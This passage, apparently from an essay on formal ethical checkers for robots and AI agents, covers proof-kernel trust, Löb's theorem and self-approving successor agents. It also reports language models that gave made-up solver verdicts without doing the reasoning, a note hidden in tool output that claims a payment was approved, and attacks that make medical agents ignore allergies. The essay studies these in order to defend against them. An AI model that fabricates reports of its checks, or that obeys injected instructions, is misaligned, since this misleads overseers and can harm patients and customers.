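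Line 2 cites itself. A checker that doesn't test whether cited lines come earlier would accept it, and any permission could be proved the same way. An auditor has a good chance of noticing the missing test in a program of two hundred lines, but a much smaller chance in a theorem prover of two hundred thousand lines.

Lean and Isabelle both check proofs with a relatively small core program called a kernel. A robot with an embedded semantics relies on the kernel of its host proof assistant. That kernel is longer than a checker for deontic logic, but many people use it for other work, so someone else may find its bugs first. The deontic checker is easier to read, but perhaps only one hospital has ever run it.

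Trusting the kernel isn't quite enough. Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so Sankar and colleagues run a script that rejects any theorem that depends on it or on a nonstandard axiom. Their checker runs as compiled code, so its answers also depend on Lean's compiler. They later replayed the logs of the customer-service experiments in Lean, which reproduced all 7,720 decisions and checked each of the 1,613 refusals under the policy as a theorem.

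The verdict must also come from the checker itself. Wang and colleagues asked the five language models to run the solver on their own formulas and report what it returned. The models reported verdicts without doing the formal reasoning, and some of these verdicts contradicted the solver's. For all five models, the reported verdicts matched the human labels more often than the solver's did, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the made-up verdicts.

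### Why an agent can't certify its own calculus

The robot might have an assistant, a faster computer that searches for proofs in the same system, S. If the assistant reports that S proves "the robot may give the injection", the robot needs a further principle to act on this report without seeing the proof, namely that any sentence S proves is true. We might hope the robot could prove this principle in S.

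It can't, provided that S is consistent and strong enough to describe its own proofs, which takes some basic arithmetic. In such a system, we can construct a sentence G that means "S does not prove G". Now suppose that S proves the principle for every sentence, including G. We can then reason inside S:

1. If S proves G, then G is true, by the principle.
2. If S proves G, then S does not prove G, from 1 and the meaning of G.
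3. So S does not prove G.
4. That is what G says, so G.
5. Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of G, so S proves G.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so S is inconsistent. *Löb's theorem* gives the more precise result that a consistent system S of this kind proves "if S proves A, then A" only when S also proves A. The robot can trust S about the injection only if S already proves that the injection is permissible.

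Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, concludes that the robot would have to fetch the assistant's proof and check it line by line. This usually takes little computation with a small checker, but it is impractical if the proof is astronomically long and impossible if the proof doesn't exist yet.

The second difficulty arises when a robot has to approve its own successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn. If the new robot will act only on proofs in S, the old robot can establish this by examining the design. But it can't prove that everything the new robot does will be permissible, because it would need the principle that whatever S proves is true. It could instead approve a successor with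 a weaker system that S proves sound, but that successor would then need a successor with a weaker system still.

One reply is that designers could let the robot act on a proof that "S proves A" in place of a proof of A. This solves the problem with the assistant. But Weaver notes that the robot might prove only "A is true or S proves A". Either part alone would allow the action, but the robot can't prove either one.

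Weaver therefore adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that someone has a perfect justification for asserting. The extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", so designers would have to let the robot act on assertibility alone. Weaver shows that the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic assertible if the original system S is sound, so this guarantee still depends on trusting S.

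Simply assuming that successors are trustworthy creates another problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents that put a task off forever because they can always do it later. A robot might leave a dose unrecorded because it expects tomorrow's robot to record it, and tomorrow's robot might reason the same way.

Other replies give up proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that produces revisable estimates could plausibly trust itself. Such agents can't guarantee that every action has a proof, as the proof requirement does.

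Logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs, and proposes two replacements. If we read "S proves" in the argument above as "the robot knows", we get a contradiction from the ordinary assumptions that the robot knows only truths and knows whatever it can prove.

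Engineers can still prove that S is sound in a stronger theory. Ordinary mathematics proves that standard deontic logic is sound, and set theory does the same for the higher-order logic behind Isabelle. But the stronger theory can't prove its own soundness either, so people eventually have to accept a theory for other reasons, such as long experience with it. A proof within S that S is sound would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is sound.

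A calculus for standard deontic logic depends less on outside assumptions than an embedding does, because the calculus is a much weaker system than the logic that hosts the embedding. But the calculus is too weak to describe its own proofs, so a robot needs a stronger system to reason about its successor.

### The facts

Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot with a flawless ethical reasoner and one rule, which is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. The operator then steers the robot until it faces the red tower and tells it to "go straight". The robot drives into the tower because nobody had told it what going straight would do.

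A programmer can add that fact, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighboring tower might topple into it. A robot that tried to check every such possibility would never move. This is a version of the *frame problem*, the problem of working out which effects of an action matter without examining all the ones that don't.

Briggs's operator can also lie to the robot. One version believes everything it hears, so the operator says that its sensor is broken and the tower is really green. The next version trusts its sensors over the operator, who then claims that the owner has given the tower away. A third version stops believing anyone who has given an unethical order, which makes it useless to people who gave one only because they forgot which tower is which.

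Sankar and colleagues guard against some of these tricks by restricting what counts as a fact. If a note hidden in a tool's output says that the customer has approved a payment, their checker ignores it and looks for a confirmation in its own records.

Honest observers can also disagree. In an example from *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, a 2023 paper from Bringsjord's laboratory, Alice sees a blue cube on a table where Bob sees an orange sphere. Deduction can't determine who is right, so the paper has a program weigh competing arguments by how likely their claims are. Its lead author, after three decades in the field, knew of only a few systems that properly combine automated reasoning with attention and perception.

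Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider contradictory reports from several machines virtually inevitable. If one sensor reports an allergy and another reports none, and the robot stores both claims as facts, classical logic lets it prove anything. The robot can more safely store "sensor 1 reports an allergy" and "sensor 2 reports no allergy", because both can be true. It then needs a rule for deciding what to believe, and designers have to trust that rule too.

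Neither encoding can reveal that a recorded fact is false. But a proof in the deontic calculus lists the facts it relies on in the policy's vocabulary, so a nurse can read "the patient is not allergic" and check the chart. A countermodel is more useful when a fact is missing. In an example from An and colleagues, a chatbot says that $35.40 won't get a senior into a park. The solver returns a case in which $35.40 is enough because the visitor buys discounted credit first, which shows that the answer depends on something nobody had mentioned.

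### From the approved action to the machine

A proof ends with a formula, and Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola note that software must translate this formula into lower-level commands for the robot's motors. If the robot proves that it may give 5 milligrams of a drug, but the pump's software treats the number as milliliters, the patient gets the wrong dose even though the policy, the proof and the facts are all correct.

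Commands can also bypass the ethical check. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola compare adding safeguards on top of the operating system for obviously dangerous abilities only with building the check into the operating system, so that all the robot's software must comply with it. They argue that only the second design can guarantee that the policy stays in force.

The theorem about the Lean checker likewise covers only calls that pass through the checker, and the effects of some tool calls are hard to predict. In attacks on the DTap benchmark, 13% of the calls that the checker stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't determine, such as general shell commands. Five types of direct attack on medical agents, including attempts to manipulate a diagnosis or make the agent ignore an allergy, still succeeded 21.4% to 37.0% of the time. Such attacks can do harm through the agent's reply alone,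 which the checker doesn't examine.

A calculus or an embedding makes such errors easier to find only if engineers also describe the machinery in formulas. They could write down how the pump responds to each command and prove that an approved dose produces the right flow, but they would still have to run the pump and measure what comes out.
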